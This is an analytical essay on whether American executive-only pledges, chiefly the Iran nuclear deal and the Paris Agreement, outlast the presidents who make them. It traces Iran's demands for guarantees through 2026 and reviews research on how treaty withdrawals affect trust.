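In May 2015 Congress passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which barred Obama from waiving sanctions while Congress reviewed the deal for up to 60 days. In September the House defeated a bill to approve the deal, 269 to 162. In the Senate, 58 members backed a resolution of disapproval, two short of the 60 needed to end debate, so it never came to a final vote. Congress therefore never approved the deal. A treaty would have needed the support of two thirds of the Senate, but opponents needed two thirds of both houses to block this deal, because Obama would have vetoed a resolution of disapproval.

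### What the Security Council added

The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 on 20 July 2015, the day after the Obama administration finished sending the deal's documents to Congress. Some members of Congress thought Obama was trying to limit their options. Kerry told them that America's allies had wanted to start carrying out the deal at once, but that the administration had persuaded the allies to wait 90 days so that Congress could review it.

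The resolution ended the earlier UN sanctions once Iran had taken its first steps. It kept restrictions on arms transfers for five years and called on Iran to limit its missile work for up to eight. It also contained a procedure called snapback, which let a party to the deal restore the old UN sanctions without facing a veto. If a party complained that Iran was breaking the deal and the parties could not resolve the dispute, the Council would vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Any permanent member could veto keeping them lifted, and the old sanctions would return. The process would take 65 days.

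Security Council resolutions can bind every UN member, and European diplomats argued that the resolution endorsing the Iran deal made the deal binding on all its parties. The Obama and Trump administrations both rejected that argument. Weybrecht points out that the resolution did not require the United States to lift its own sanctions, which was the part of the deal that mattered most to Iran. Even if the Europeans were right, it is hard to see how anyone could have enforced the resolution, because the United States could veto any Council action against itself.

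Snapback didn't help Iran either, because it could only restore sanctions on Iran. If the United States stopped meeting its commitments, Iran's main remedy was to stop meeting its own. Iran stated in paragraph 26 of the deal that it would treat the return of US sanctions as grounds for abandoning its commitments "in whole or in part."

### How Trump left

Trump had called the deal a disaster during his campaign, but he kept the United States in it for more than fifteen months after taking office. His administration renewed the sanctions waivers and twice certified in 2017 that Iran was complying. Secretary of State Rex Tillerson, Defense Secretary James Mattis and the national security adviser, H.R. McMaster, wanted to stay in. According to Leverett and Leverett, they argued that the United States had no internationally acceptable reason to leave while the IAEA was confirming Iran's compliance.

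On 13 October 2017 Trump refused to give Congress the certification that the review act required every 90 days, saying the sanctions relief was out of proportion to what Iran had done. He also said American participation "can be cancelled by me, as President, at any time." His refusal let Congress restore the sanctions through a fast procedure that needed only simple majorities. Republicans controlled both houses, but Congress did not use the procedure.

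Trump renewed the waivers for the last time on 12 January 2018. He said he would leave unless Congress and the European allies secured four changes:

- immediate inspection of any site the inspectors asked to see;
- a guarantee that Iran would never come close to having a nuclear weapon;
- no end date for the nuclear limits;
- severe sanctions on Iran's missile programme.

American officials spent the next few months negotiating with Britain, France and Germany. A State Department official later said the talks "got close." Meanwhile, Trump replaced Tillerson with Pompeo, who had asked about the missing signatures, and McMaster with John Bolton, another opponent of the deal. Trump announced the US withdrawal four days before the central bank waiver was due to expire.

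On 8 May, Trump objected mostly to what the deal left out. It did not limit Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups in the region, and the money from sanctions relief could help pay for both. The main limits on enrichment would also expire. These descriptions were accurate, although people could reasonably disagree about whether they justified leaving. Trump said renewed pressure would bring Iran back to negotiate a better deal.

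Trump had much less evidence that Iran was cheating. Every IAEA report since January 2016 had found that Iran was meeting its nuclear obligations. Pompeo told a Senate committee on 12 April 2018, less than a month before the exit, that he had seen no evidence that Iran was violating the deal. In February and November 2016, Iran had exceeded its limit of 130 metric tons of heavy water, which is used in some reactors. Both times, it got back under the limit by sending the excess abroad.

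Trump also cited documents that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had presented a week earlier as proof that Iran had lied about its nuclear weapons programme. The documents concerned past work, and the IAEA had already concluded in December 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb until the end of 2003. The agency also said then that it had no credible evidence of such work after 2009. In June 2018 an American diplomat told the agency's board that the documents reaffirmed this conclusion. Critics of the inspections had a somewhat better point, because the IAEA had not reported whether it had asked to visit any military sites. Its director general, Yukiya Amano, said only that inspectors had been able to go everywhere they needed to.

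The deal had no withdrawal clause, but it had a dispute procedure that the United States could have used to restore UN sanctions as well as its own. The review act also had a procedure for reporting a serious Iranian breach to Congress. Trump used neither. Both would have required his administration to accuse Iran of breaking the deal, and Katzman and colleagues note that other governments would have questioned such a charge without support from the IAEA. Trump instead used his own powers over sanctions, which did not require him to show that Iran had done anything wrong.

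The administration restored all the sanctions that the United States had lifted under the deal, after giving companies time to wind down their business with Iran. The first group returned in August 2018. The rest, including those on energy, shipping and banking, followed on 5 November, according to the American Society of International Law. The Treasury blacklisted more than 700 people, companies, aircraft and ships, some of them for a second time. The administration temporarily let eight countries keep importing Iranian oil if they kept reducing their purchases, but it ended those exceptions on 2 May 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service.

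The other parties stayed in the deal. But many of the restored sanctions applied to foreign companies, so the American exit took away much of the trade that Europe and China could offer Iran. Iran stayed within the deal's limits at first but later began to exceed them.

### Did the United States break a promise?

Defenders of the exit often argue that the United States broke no promise because it had never made a binding one, and that Iran knew this. National Review's *A Trip Down Memory Lane* used the State Department's letter to Pompeo to argue that the deal was not binding. Jaffer argues that Cotton's letter had warned Iran and the other governments of this.

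The warning was clear and Iran probably took it seriously, so it would be hard to argue that anyone tricked its leaders. Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, accepted the deal in October 2015 while stressing that he did not trust the United States to carry it out fully. The State Department's letter became public in late November, about a month before Iran shipped its uranium to Russia, so Iran's leaders could still have stopped. They seem to have decided that an unreliable promise was worth having, perhaps because they expected a Democrat to win in 2016 or because they badly needed sanctions relief.

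A political commitment is still a promise, even though it isn't legally binding. In 1991, in papers it sent to the Senate with an earlier arms treaty, the State Department explained that a government making such a commitment "has given a promise to honor that commitment." The department added that the government could withdraw without legal penalty, but the other side could respond politically. Jaffer himself quotes this passage. He also reads the JCPOA as an attempt to commit the United States to waive sanctions for fifteen years if Iran complied. Iran was complying when Trump stopped waiving them.

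In their warning, Cotton and his colleagues could tell Iran how much to discount Obama's promise, but they could not withdraw it for him. Similarly, if a neighbour tells a bank that a borrower won't repay, the bank takes a known risk by lending, but the borrower still owes the money. The case also differs from Paris, which had an exit clause.

Preble (2018) wrote in *Can America’s Credibility Survive the Death of the Iran Nuclear Deal?* that Iranians who had negotiated in good faith and accepted severe limits would now be accused at home of having been fools to believe the Americans. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Meaning of Withdrawal* partly defended leaving, arguing that states keep agreements that serve their interests and may quit others if they accept some damage to their reputation. That is a reasonable account of how governments behave, but it still treats withdrawal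 as damaging.

So the defence answers the charge that the United States broke the law or deceived Iran, but it does not show that the United States kept its word. It also creates a problem for any later president who wants to make a deal alone. If a public warning from the opposing party is enough to excuse an exit, a foreign government has little reason to expect an executive-only pledge to outlast the president who made it when the other party opposes it.

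## What did Iran demand the next time it negotiated?

Iran kept to the nuclear limits for a year after Trump left the deal. Relief from US sanctions had lasted about 28 months, from January 2016 to May 2018, while the main limits on enrichment were meant to last ten to fifteen years. In every later negotiation, Iran had to allow for the risk that the US would leave again.

### Taking the concessions back

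On 8 May 2019, a year after Trump's announcement, President Hassan Rouhani said Iran would stop observing the caps on its stockpiles. He gave the remaining parties 60 days to restore Iran's oil sales and banking links, and threatened further steps if they failed. Iran cited paragraph 26 of the deal as justification.

| Date | Iran's step | Limit in the deal |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Stockpile passes 300 kilograms; enrichment rises to about 4.5 percent | 300 kilograms; 3.67 percent |
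| September 2019 | Unrestricted work on advanced centrifuges | Tight limits on research |
| November 2019 | Enrichment resumes at Fordow | No nuclear material there |
| January 2020 | No limit on the number of centrifuges | 5,060 enriching uranium |
| January 2021 | Enrichment to 20 percent at Fordow | 3.67 percent |
| February 2021 | End of the extra inspections | Inspectors may ask to see undeclared sites |
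| April 2021 | Enrichment to 60 percent at Natanz | 3.67 percent |

Iran announced the early steps in advance, let inspectors confirm them and said it would reverse them if trade resumed. Its steps in 2021 were more serious. In December 2020, days after the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was assassinated, Iran's parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20 percent and fewer inspections unless sanctions were eased. Iran began enriching to 60 percent after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. Enriching uranium to 60 percent takes nearly all the work needed to reach weapons grade.

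By then Biden had won the presidency after promising to return to the deal. Iran was therefore expanding its programme fastest when it faced a president who wanted to lift the sanctions, which suggests it was not only reacting to Trump.

### The guarantee Biden could not give

Talks on restoring the deal opened in Vienna in April 2021. The Iranians refused to meet the Americans directly, so European diplomats carried messages between them. Iran had gone first in 2015, but Khamenei had said in February that this time the United States would have to lift its sanctions, and Iran would check that the relief was real, before Iran returned to the limits.

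Iran also wanted a guarantee that the United States would not leave again. It pressed harder for one after Ebrahim Raisi, a conservative, replaced Rouhani in August 2021. American officials, including the chief negotiator, Robert Malley, answered that no president could bind a successor. In October 2021 Biden joined the British, French and German leaders in a statement that the United States would stay in the deal as long as Iran complied, but he could speak only for his own administration.

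The American answer was right about every form of agreement Biden might have used. The Senate would not have approved a treaty, and a later president could probably have withdrawn from one unilaterally anyway. Congress could have come closest to a guarantee by repealing the sanctions laws, but a president could still have imposed new sanctions under the emergency powers Congress granted in 1977. In February 2022, 33 Republican senators wrote to Biden that the next administration would probably abandon any deal that was not a treaty. Cotton and his colleagues had given Iran's leaders a similar warning seven years earlier.

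So the negotiators looked for substitutes. Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, told the Financial Times that month that Congress could at least issue a political statement supporting the deal. Congress never issued one, though even a statement without legal force would have made it harder for the members who backed it to applaud a later exit.

Another idea was to protect foreign companies. After 2018 many firms had to abandon contracts in Iran within months to keep their access to the American market. Press accounts of the 2022 drafts described a grace period in which firms could continue business they had begun under the deal, even if the United States left. This would have delayed part of the damage from a withdrawal, as the notice period in the Paris Agreement does, but it would not have stopped a president from leaving. A future administration would also have had to honour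 the grace period, and a cautious bank might not have relied on that.

Iran wanted to store its advanced centrifuges at home under the IAEA's seal, while Western governments wanted it to destroy them or send them abroad. Iran could reinstall stored centrifuges much faster than it could replace destroyed ones, which would take years. Storage would therefore have made Iran's commitments easier to reverse, more like the American ones, which a president could reverse by letting a waiver lapse.

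This would have required the United States to accept weaker limits. By early 2022 American officials had concluded that a restored deal could no longer keep Iran a year away from having enough uranium for a bomb, mainly because Iran had learned so much from running advanced centrifuges. Storing the centrifuges in Iran would have shortened that time further.

Iran also wanted to see that it could sell oil and receive the money through banks before it made concessions that were hard to undo. One draft from February 2022 reportedly began with Iran suspending enrichment above 5 percent while other governments released Iranian money frozen in South Korea. Waivers of oil sanctions would have come later.

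The talks failed in September 2022 over the guarantee and two other demands that would not have made an American promise more durable. Iran wanted the United States to take the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, off a list of terrorist organisations. It also wanted the IAEA to close an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites.

### Talks, bombs and snapback in 2025

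Trump returned to office in January 2025 and soon wrote to Khamenei proposing new talks, which began in Oman on 12 April. Iranian officials told reporters they wanted a guarantee that Trump would not quit a second deal. They also refused to dismantle their centrifuges, stop enriching or reduce their stockpile below what the 2015 deal had allowed.

The Iranians had trouble establishing what the United States wanted. On 14 April Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, suggested in a television interview that Iran could keep enriching uranium to 3.67 percent. The next day he said it had to eliminate enrichment, and that became the American position.

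The two sides held five rounds of talks and had scheduled a sixth for 15 June, but Israel attacked Iran on 13 June. On 22 June American aircraft bombed nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and a ceasefire followed two days later. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the attacks began. That would be enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. After the attacks, Iran restricted inspections, and the agency could no longer confirm where the material was.

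Britain, France and Germany then used snapback to restore the old UN sanctions. The Trump administration had tried to use it in August 2020, but most members of the Security Council held that the United States had given up the right by leaving the deal. The three European governments had stayed in the deal, so they had a much stronger claim. They started the process on 28 August 2025, a few weeks before the option expired, but offered a delay if Iran reopened talks with Washington, let inspectors back in and accounted for its stockpile. They judged that Iran had not done enough, and the sanctions returned at the end of September.

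Iran argued that the Europeans had no right to punish it for exceeding the deal's limits, because it had done so only after the United States broke the deal. Russia and China agreed and tried but failed to postpone the sanctions. Iran had now lost almost everything it received in 2015, including relief from UN sanctions, which no American president could have withdrawn by letting a waiver lapse.

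### The memorandum of June 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Israel killed Khamenei that day with the help of American intelligence, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026). His son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran fired on Israel and Gulf states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route, by attacking ships. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in early April. On 17 June Trump signed a memorandum of understanding at Versailles, and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed it in Tehran.

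The memorandum had the signatures that the 2015 deal lacked, but it was still a political commitment. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) describes the memorandum's 14 paragraphs. Both countries declared a permanent end to military operations and promised not to attack each other again. Iran repeated its promise never to obtain nuclear weapons. The two sides left the future of enrichment to a final deal, which they had 60 days to negotiate unless they agreed to extend the talks.

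The United States agreed to end all US and UN sanctions on Iran, on a schedule to be set in the final deal. Until then, it would issue waivers letting Iran sell oil freely at once, according to an Associated Press report that ABC7 Los Angeles published as *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The report contrasts this with 2015, when Iran got relief for its oil only at the end of the negotiations, and concludes that the new deal gave Iran several benefits up front for little in return.

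Iran's main nuclear concession was to dilute its highly enriched uranium inside the country under IAEA supervision. Under the 2015 deal it had shipped uranium to Russia, and had no way of getting it back when Trump withdrew. Dilution moves the uranium further from weapons grade, but Iran would keep it and could enrich it again if it still had working centrifuges. Days before the signing, Iran Herald's *Chance for Peace* had relayed a CBS News report that Iran would stop enriching for 15 to 20 years and dismantle its nuclear sites, but the memorandum required neither.

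Congress did not vote on the memorandum before it took effect. *Trump's Iran deal greeted with skepticism and scrutiny on Capitol Hill* (Jalonick, Mascaro and Cappelletti, 2026) reports that Republicans at the Capitol said they needed more information about it. The review act of 2015 gave them a legal basis for asking, because it covers nuclear agreements with Iran in any form, including political commitments, and bars sanctions relief while Congress reviews them. Immediate oil waivers seem hard to reconcile with that bar.

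Iran could not have thought the promise was firm. After signing, Trump said that "if I don't like it, we'll go back to shooting at them." Mojtaba Khamenei said he had allowed the signing although he held a "different view" of what the text should include. Iranian officials adopted the phrase "commitment for commitment", meaning that Iran would keep its commitments only as far as the United States kept its own.

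### Three weeks later

The memorandum required Iran only to use its "best efforts" to keep ships in the strait safe, according to ABC News, and the two governments soon disagreed about what that meant. At the end of June the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated. The United States launched heavier strikes beginning on 7 July, and the next day Trump declared the ceasefire "over", 21 days after signing the memorandum.

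He restored the naval blockade of Iran a week later. Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026) reported in mid-July that neither government had formally cancelled the memorandum and that each accused the other of violating it first. *Third betrayal of diplomacy* (2026), from Iranian state television's Press TV, quoted the foreign ministry as saying that American attacks had violated every element of the agreement. Ravid (2026), in *Vance leads behind-the-scenes push for new Iran deal*, instead attributes the collapse to the Revolutionary Guard's renewed attacks on ships. If that is right, Iran broke the agreement at least as much as the United States did, and American negotiators had reason to doubt Iranian promises too.

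In September, Geo News' *Iran's seven conditions to open Hormuz Strait revealed* (2026) listed the demands that Iran had sent through intermediaries but had not published itself. The right-hand column covers how long Iran could expect each concession to last.

| Iran's condition | Could Washington take it back? |
|---|---|
| Lift the naval blockade | Yes, within a day |
| Return frozen assets | Not once Iran has moved or spent the money |
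| Lift sanctions on oil exports | Yes, but Iran keeps what it has earned |
| Halt military operations and threats | Yes, at once |
| End the war on Iran and its regional allies | Yes, and so could Israel |
| Withdraw US forces from around Iran's borders | Yes, but slowly and visibly |
| Pay compensation and leave Iran's nuclear and missile capabilities alone | The promise, yes; the money, no |

Most of the concessions on the list are easy to reverse, so the order of events mattered a great deal to Iran. Mohsen Rezaei, its top security official, said on 5 November that Iran would not negotiate or open the strait "as long as they do not execute our seven conditions." AsiaOne's *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026) reports that Iran had sent a nuclear proposal but would discuss it only after the United States had met the seven demands. The United States wanted nuclear issues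 in the first round of talks. It had already granted oil waivers before a nuclear deal once, in June, and got little in return.

Vice President JD Vance took charge of the American effort that autumn. He wrote to Rezaei in October to propose direct talks and spoke almost daily with Qatari and Pakistani mediators, according to Ravid. Qatar put forward a draft, but a senior Iranian official told Mills and Hafezi that it did not amount to an offer (*Iran sees only unacceptable ideas in latest mediation to end war*, 2026). Days of further talks ended in early November with changed proposals but no breakthrough.

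Later that month, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said he wanted guarantees that Washington was serious before going further. He also said Iran had to keep its enriched uranium in the country, although he thought "a fair solution" was possible. Trump replied that Iran wanted a deal, but not one he could accept, according to Reuters' *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026).

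*Iran Keeps Diplomatic Offer Alive as Trump Rejects Terms* (2026), from the small regional outlet The Levant Files, describes an Iranian plan for matching steps to reopen the strait. Iran first proposed a longer timetable, then shortened it to two days. That leaves either side very little time to accept a concession and then back out, though it makes little sense as a way to rebuild trust. In 2015, by contrast, Iran accepted a schedule on which Congress might not repeal the sanctions until 2023.

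By 5 December the memorandum had effectively collapsed and nothing had replaced it. At a conference in Doha that day, Araghchi said diplomacy could resume if the United States agreed to the seven demands, and that Iran was also ready for another war, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Iran ready to restart diplomacy if US agrees to Tehran's demands*.

### Distrust or Iran's own aims?

Since 2018, Iran has repeatedly asked to receive benefits before making concessions, tried to keep the means of reversing those concessions, and preferred benefits that would arrive soon. A government that expected American promises to be short-lived would do all this. But Iran might have made many of the same demands even if the United States had been perfectly reliable.

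Good evidence supports that view. American intelligence agencies believed Iran wanted to be on the threshold of having a nuclear weapon without building one, according to a CBS report relayed by Iran Herald. A country with that aim would want to keep its centrifuges and uranium whoever was president. Iran is also the only country without a weapons programme to have enriched uranium to 60 percent, according to the IAEA. And some Iranian hard-liners saw the war as a chance to gain more. After the Republicans lost both houses of Congress in November 2026, a column in the Iranian outlet Raja News argued for keeping up the pressure on Washington and raising energy prices instead of accepting a quick American exit, according to CNN's account, relayed in EconoTimes' *CNN* (2026).

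One way to separate the explanations is to ask what Iran would have wanted even if it had trusted Washington completely. It would still have wanted its oil revenue, enrichment at home and fewer American forces nearby, and after the war it would have wanted compensation. It would have had much less use for a statement from Congress, a grace period for foreign firms or time to check that banks were handling its money. Storing centrifuges fits both explanations, because it protects Iran against an American exit and keeps it closer to a bomb.

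Iran's demand that the United States act first is also ambiguous. It may reflect distrust, but a government that has closed the Strait of Hormuz may make such a demand simply because it can. Still, Iran acted first in 2015, when it already distrusted the United States and wanted both sanctions relief and a large nuclear programme. By 2021 it was less willing to take that risk, and the US exit in 2018 is the obvious candidate for the cause.

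The effect of that exit is much harder to isolate after June 2025. By then Iran's leaders had to worry about being bombed during negotiations as well as about the next election, and a guarantee against a future president would not have helped them with Trump, who was already in office. The Vienna talks are therefore the best evidence of how Iran judged an American promise that might lapse with a change of president. At the time, the United States had not yet bombed Iranian territory and Biden wanted to return to the deal, but Iran still spent more than a year asking what would happen when he left office.

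## What did other governments and publics conclude about American reliability?

Iran had good reason to distrust the United States after 2018. Most other governments lost far less when the United States left the two agreements. If they also began to trust American promises less, the withdrawals damaged American credibility well beyond Iran.

### How far does a broken promise travel?

Political scientists use "reputation" to mean a belief about how a government tends to behave, based on its past actions. They have argued for decades about how far such beliefs spread. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations*, a study of what happens after a state leaves a treaty, reviews the main positions.

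Thomas Schelling in 1966, and more recently Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, argued that breaking a commitment affects a state's dealings on other subjects and with governments that had no part in the original bargain. Daryl Press disagreed, arguing that leaders deciding whether to believe a rival look at its present power and interests and pay little attention to its record. In a related argument about treaties, Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner held that states cooperate when it suits them, so an exit mostly shows that interests have already changed.

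Other scholars think reputations are real but narrow. George Downs and Michael Jones argued in 2002 that a state has several reputations, so its conduct on one subject may be weak evidence of how it will act on another. Jonathan Renshon, Allan Dafoe and Paul Huth asked in 2018 whether a reputation belongs to a state, to its leader or to both.

These views predict different losses of trust. If Schelling was right, every government should have trusted every American promise less after 2018. If Downs and Jones were right, leaving a climate agreement should have hurt the United States mainly in climate talks. If reputations belong to leaders, some trust should have returned when Biden took office. Even on Press's view, a government that ignored the past completely would still trust an executive-only pledge less if it expected the next president to want something else.

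### What treaty members do after an exit

Schmidt tested these ideas on the UN's public register of treaties, which held 2,579 multilateral treaties with at least one recorded ratification between 1945 and 2010. States joined them 74,255 times and left them 1,430 times. Many of the departures were friendly, as when all the members ended an old treaty together. Schmidt set those aside and focused on 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty that still bound the others.

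For each withdrawal, Schmidt counted how many of the departing state's existing treaties each other state joined per year. In 1975, for instance, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already ratified, so its score towards the United States that year was four. Schmidt then compared members of the abandoned treaty with similar states outside it. The two groups had similar levels of trade and treaty-making with the departing state in the four years before it left.

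The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among non-members from the change among members:

effect = (members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before)

In a made-up example from Schmidt, two members go from joining 1.5 treaties each on average to 0.5, a decline of 1. Four non-members go from 1 to 0.5, a decline of 0.5. The non-members' decline shows what would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the exit is half a treaty fewer per member.

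In the real data, members' ratifications fell by 7.9 percent relative to those of non-members over the seven years from the exit. The fall was 5.3 percent after one year and 9.8 percent after four. A typical treaty had about 25 members. Together they joined the departing state in about 339 treaties over the seven years, compared with about 368 had it not left.

Non-members hardly changed their behaviour, even though withdrawals are public. This counts against the view that a broken promise lowers trust everywhere. Members also showed no consistent sign of pulling back before the exit, which is a problem for Goldsmith and Posner. Schmidt's explanation is that governments learn mostly from their own experience. The remaining members feel abandoned, have to defend the treaty in public and must deal with the consequences of the departure.

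Following the rules did not protect the states that left. The timing of 220 of the 222 exits matched the treaty's withdrawal clause. The American exits from Paris were also lawful, but on this evidence that would not have spared the United States much. The effect was also larger when, as with Paris, a major power left, the treaty had many members and the UN secretary-general was its official keeper.

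The effect also depended on the treaty's subject. When a state left a security or economic treaty, other members also joined fewer treaties with it on human rights and the environment. When it left an environmental or human rights treaty, they joined fewer agreements of that kind, but the effect on security and economic treaties was weak and may have begun before the exit. Downs and Jones therefore seem to be partly right. Leaving a climate agreement should do limited harm to arms control or trade talks, while leaving a nuclear agreement could do harm in many fields.

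Schmidt also checked whether a new leader repaired the damage, and found no real difference on average. France was an exception. After President Charles de Gaulle pulled it out of a NATO agreement on stationing troops in 1966, the other members joined fewer treaties with France until about the time of his death in 1970, and their behaviour returned to normal by 1972. Many officials had assumed they could wait for de Gaulle to go. The average result is not a very good guide to Biden's return to Paris, though, because the test counted any change of leader, including a successor who kept the same policy.

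### Why the 7.9 percent figure applies only by extension

Schmidt's data end in 2010, five years before governments concluded either pact. They cover agreements like Paris, a registered multilateral treaty that the United States left by formal notice, but not unregistered political commitments like the Iran deal. Schmidt says that informal agreements fall outside the argument. The data also leave out cases in which a state stays in a treaty but stops carrying it out, as the United States did with Paris from 2017 to 2020. Security treaties, the type closest to the Iran deal, account for only nine of the 222 exits.

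Schmidt left out treaties between two countries, mainly because the register often does not show which side ended them. A government applying the results to a direct deal with Washington therefore has to assume that experience has the same effect on two-country treaties. The study also counts treaties joined, and a government could join just as many while trusting each of them less, so the 7.9 percent figure does not measure how much less governments trust American promises.

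Reactions to the two American exits roughly fit the theory. The chair of the group of least developed countries called an American departure from Paris a "betrayal". When Trump left the Iran deal, the remaining parties expressed disappointment that the United States had not met its obligations. Australia and Japan, which were outside the deal, were milder. Malcolm Turnbull, the Australian prime minister, regretted the decision but noted that Trump had long promised it. Britain, France and Germany, which were still in the deal, are American allies just as Australia and Japan are, so alliance alone may not explain the milder reactions.

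A few other studies have similar findings. Bakaki and Böhmelt found that a country that leaves an economic organisation is less likely to make a bilateral trade agreement the following year, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* A second study by Schmidt found that when a country leaves a treaty, the remaining members reform it faster, but reform of similar treaties with similar members slows down. The slowing effect was larger.

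### Rivals and other people's deals

The non-members Schmidt studied did not react to exits, but leaders of countries hostile to the United States do talk about promises it made to others. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *American Credibility is Dangerously Low* (2019) argues that Washington worries too much about failing to carry out threats and too little about failing to deliver rewards. Its examples include two earlier disarmament deals.

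In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its nuclear programme in return for fuel oil, two reactors and eased sanctions. The oil often came late because Congress provided too little money, and the reactors were never finished. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated the deal for the United States, said that North Korean complaints about this had "some validity", though North Korea was not blameless. Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003 in exchange for better relations with the West. In 2011 the United States joined a NATO air campaign against Muammar Gaddafi's government, and rebels killed him that year.

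North Korean media later cited Libya as a reason not to disarm, and Iran's Ali Khamenei made a similar point. This seems to fit Schelling's argument, since neither country had been part of the Libyan bargain. But both still negotiated. Iran accepted the 2015 deal four years after Gaddafi's death, and North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, met Trump in Singapore five weeks after Trump left that deal. Their decisions to negotiate are better evidence than their statements, because leaders who want nuclear weapons have good reason to mention Libya whether or not it changed their minds.

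Ethics and International Affairs' *American Reliability* (2018), published two days after the United States left the Iran deal, warned that any deal Kim Jong Un made with Trump would last only as long as Trump's presidency unless it became a treaty. Its author had also heard growing unease at meetings of foreign policy experts that spring about whether the United States as a whole, not only the Trump administration, would keep its commitments.

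### Nobody followed the United States out of Paris

No other government copied Trump's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, although many people in 2017 feared that others would. Nicaragua and Syria, the only two countries that had not signed the agreement, joined it within six months of his announcement. At a summit in Hamburg that July, the other 19 members of the G20, a group of large economies, declared the agreement irreversible.

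The second exit did not start a wave of departures either. The United States became one of four nations outside the agreement, as Fiorino (2026) notes in *The Trump Administration and Climate Policy*, and by November 2026 no other party had left. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that Europe would "stay the course", according to Nie (2025), in *Cold Feet on Climate Change?*

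Indonesia and Argentina wavered on the Paris Agreement. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reported that Indonesia's climate envoy, Hashim Djojohadikusumo, suggested the agreement might no longer be "relevant" to his country, but that his own ministry then backed the agreement. President Javier Milei of Argentina considered leaving, though his government had begun discussing this before Trump's order. Argentina had joined through a law passed by its Congress, and experts quoted in an article on changemakr.asia said Milei would therefore need Congress to leave. They also warned that leaving could hurt trade with China and the European Union.

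*When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (Good Authority, 2026) describes experiments by the political scientists Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate on how these exits affect public opinion. In early January 2025, before Trump's inauguration, they showed some Americans expert forecasts that the United States would probably leave the Paris Agreement, others that it would probably stay, and others that the outcome was uncertain. They questioned some of the same people again between 23 January and 27 February, after Trump had ordered the withdrawal.

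In Argentina, researchers randomly gave people one of three texts: information about a possible Argentine withdrawal, news of the American exit, or basic facts about the agreement. In both countries, they asked people about the Paris Agreement, climate change and international law.

| Who received the signal | Effect on support for Paris | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Americans told that the US would probably leave | Lower, especially among Republicans | Republicans less supportive of international law; no meaningful change in beliefs about climate change |
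| Republicans questioned again after the order | 9.3 percentage points lower than before | No further fall in support for international law |
| Argentines told that Argentina might leave | Lower | Slightly less concern about climate change; less support for international law |
| Argentines told of the American exit | No meaningful change | Small decline in climate attitudes |

People followed their own government's lead, and the American exit barely changed Argentines' opinions. That helps explain why no other country left. The 9.3-point figure is weaker evidence than the rest because it compares the same group before and after a very busy month in American politics, without a comparison group that had not heard the news.

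The experiments did not measure trust in American promises. An Argentine could still support the Paris Agreement while concluding that American promises were worthless. The American result may matter more for reliability. If leaving makes the president's supporters like an agreement less, a later president who rejoins will face stronger opposition at home, and the renewed promise will be less likely to last.

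Other research also suggests that agreements usually survive a departure. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied 532 international organisations and found that a member's withdrawal did not, on average, make an organisation more likely to cease to exist, although the loss of a founding member did. In *After Exit* (2021), Heinkelmann-Wild counted 115 American withdrawals from multilateral institutions between 1945 and 2020, including cases where the United States only cut off funding or failed to ratify an agreement it had signed. In 65 percent of them, the remaining states kept up their membership, commitment and meetings.

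Heinkelmann-Wild estimates that agreements the United States left were about 29 percentage points less likely to survive if it had been essential to them or worked against them from outside. He contrasts the Paris Agreement, which its remaining members later strengthened, with the Iran deal, where Washington pressured the countries that stayed.

### Europe could not protect its trade with Iran

President Emmanuel Macron of France and Chancellor Angela Merkel of Germany had gone to Washington in the weeks before May 2018 to ask Trump to stay in the Iran nuclear deal. After he left, European governments tried to keep their side of it. In August 2018 the European Union updated a law to forbid European companies from obeying the restored American sanctions. Most large companies still left Iran because the American market was worth far more to them.

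In January 2019 France, Germany and Britain created a company called INSTEX to let European and Iranian firms trade without sending money through banks exposed to the United States. It completed one transaction, a shipment of medical goods in March 2020. Its owners closed it in 2023 and blamed Iran for blocking further deals. Iran had wanted to sell oil, and INSTEX never offered a way to do that.

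Macron and Merkel had put political effort into the deal and got nothing for it, so their governments had as much reason as any ally to cooperate less with Washington. But both governments later backed Biden's attempt to restore the deal, and in 2025 they helped to bring back the UN sanctions. On Iran, at least, Press's view fits European behaviour well. The French and German governments resented what the United States had done, but they still shared its aim of limiting Iran's programme and could not match its power over banks.

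The Iran deal also showed that having several members in an agreement does not necessarily protect a partner when one leaves. The American promise was worth so much more than the others that the three European powers, Russia and China could not make up for its loss, although Iran might have hoped that their presence would protect it.

### Trump's ratings and America's ratings

In spring 2017 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that a median of 22 percent of people across 37 countries had confidence in Trump to do the right thing in world affairs, compared with 64 percent for Obama at the end of his presidency, according to beSpacific's summary, *US Image Suffers as Publics Around World Question Trump's Leadership*. Favourable opinions of the United States fell less, from 64 to 49 percent (Fortune, *America's Global Image Has Plummeted Under Trump, Survey Shows*,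 2017), so many people who distrusted Trump still liked the country.

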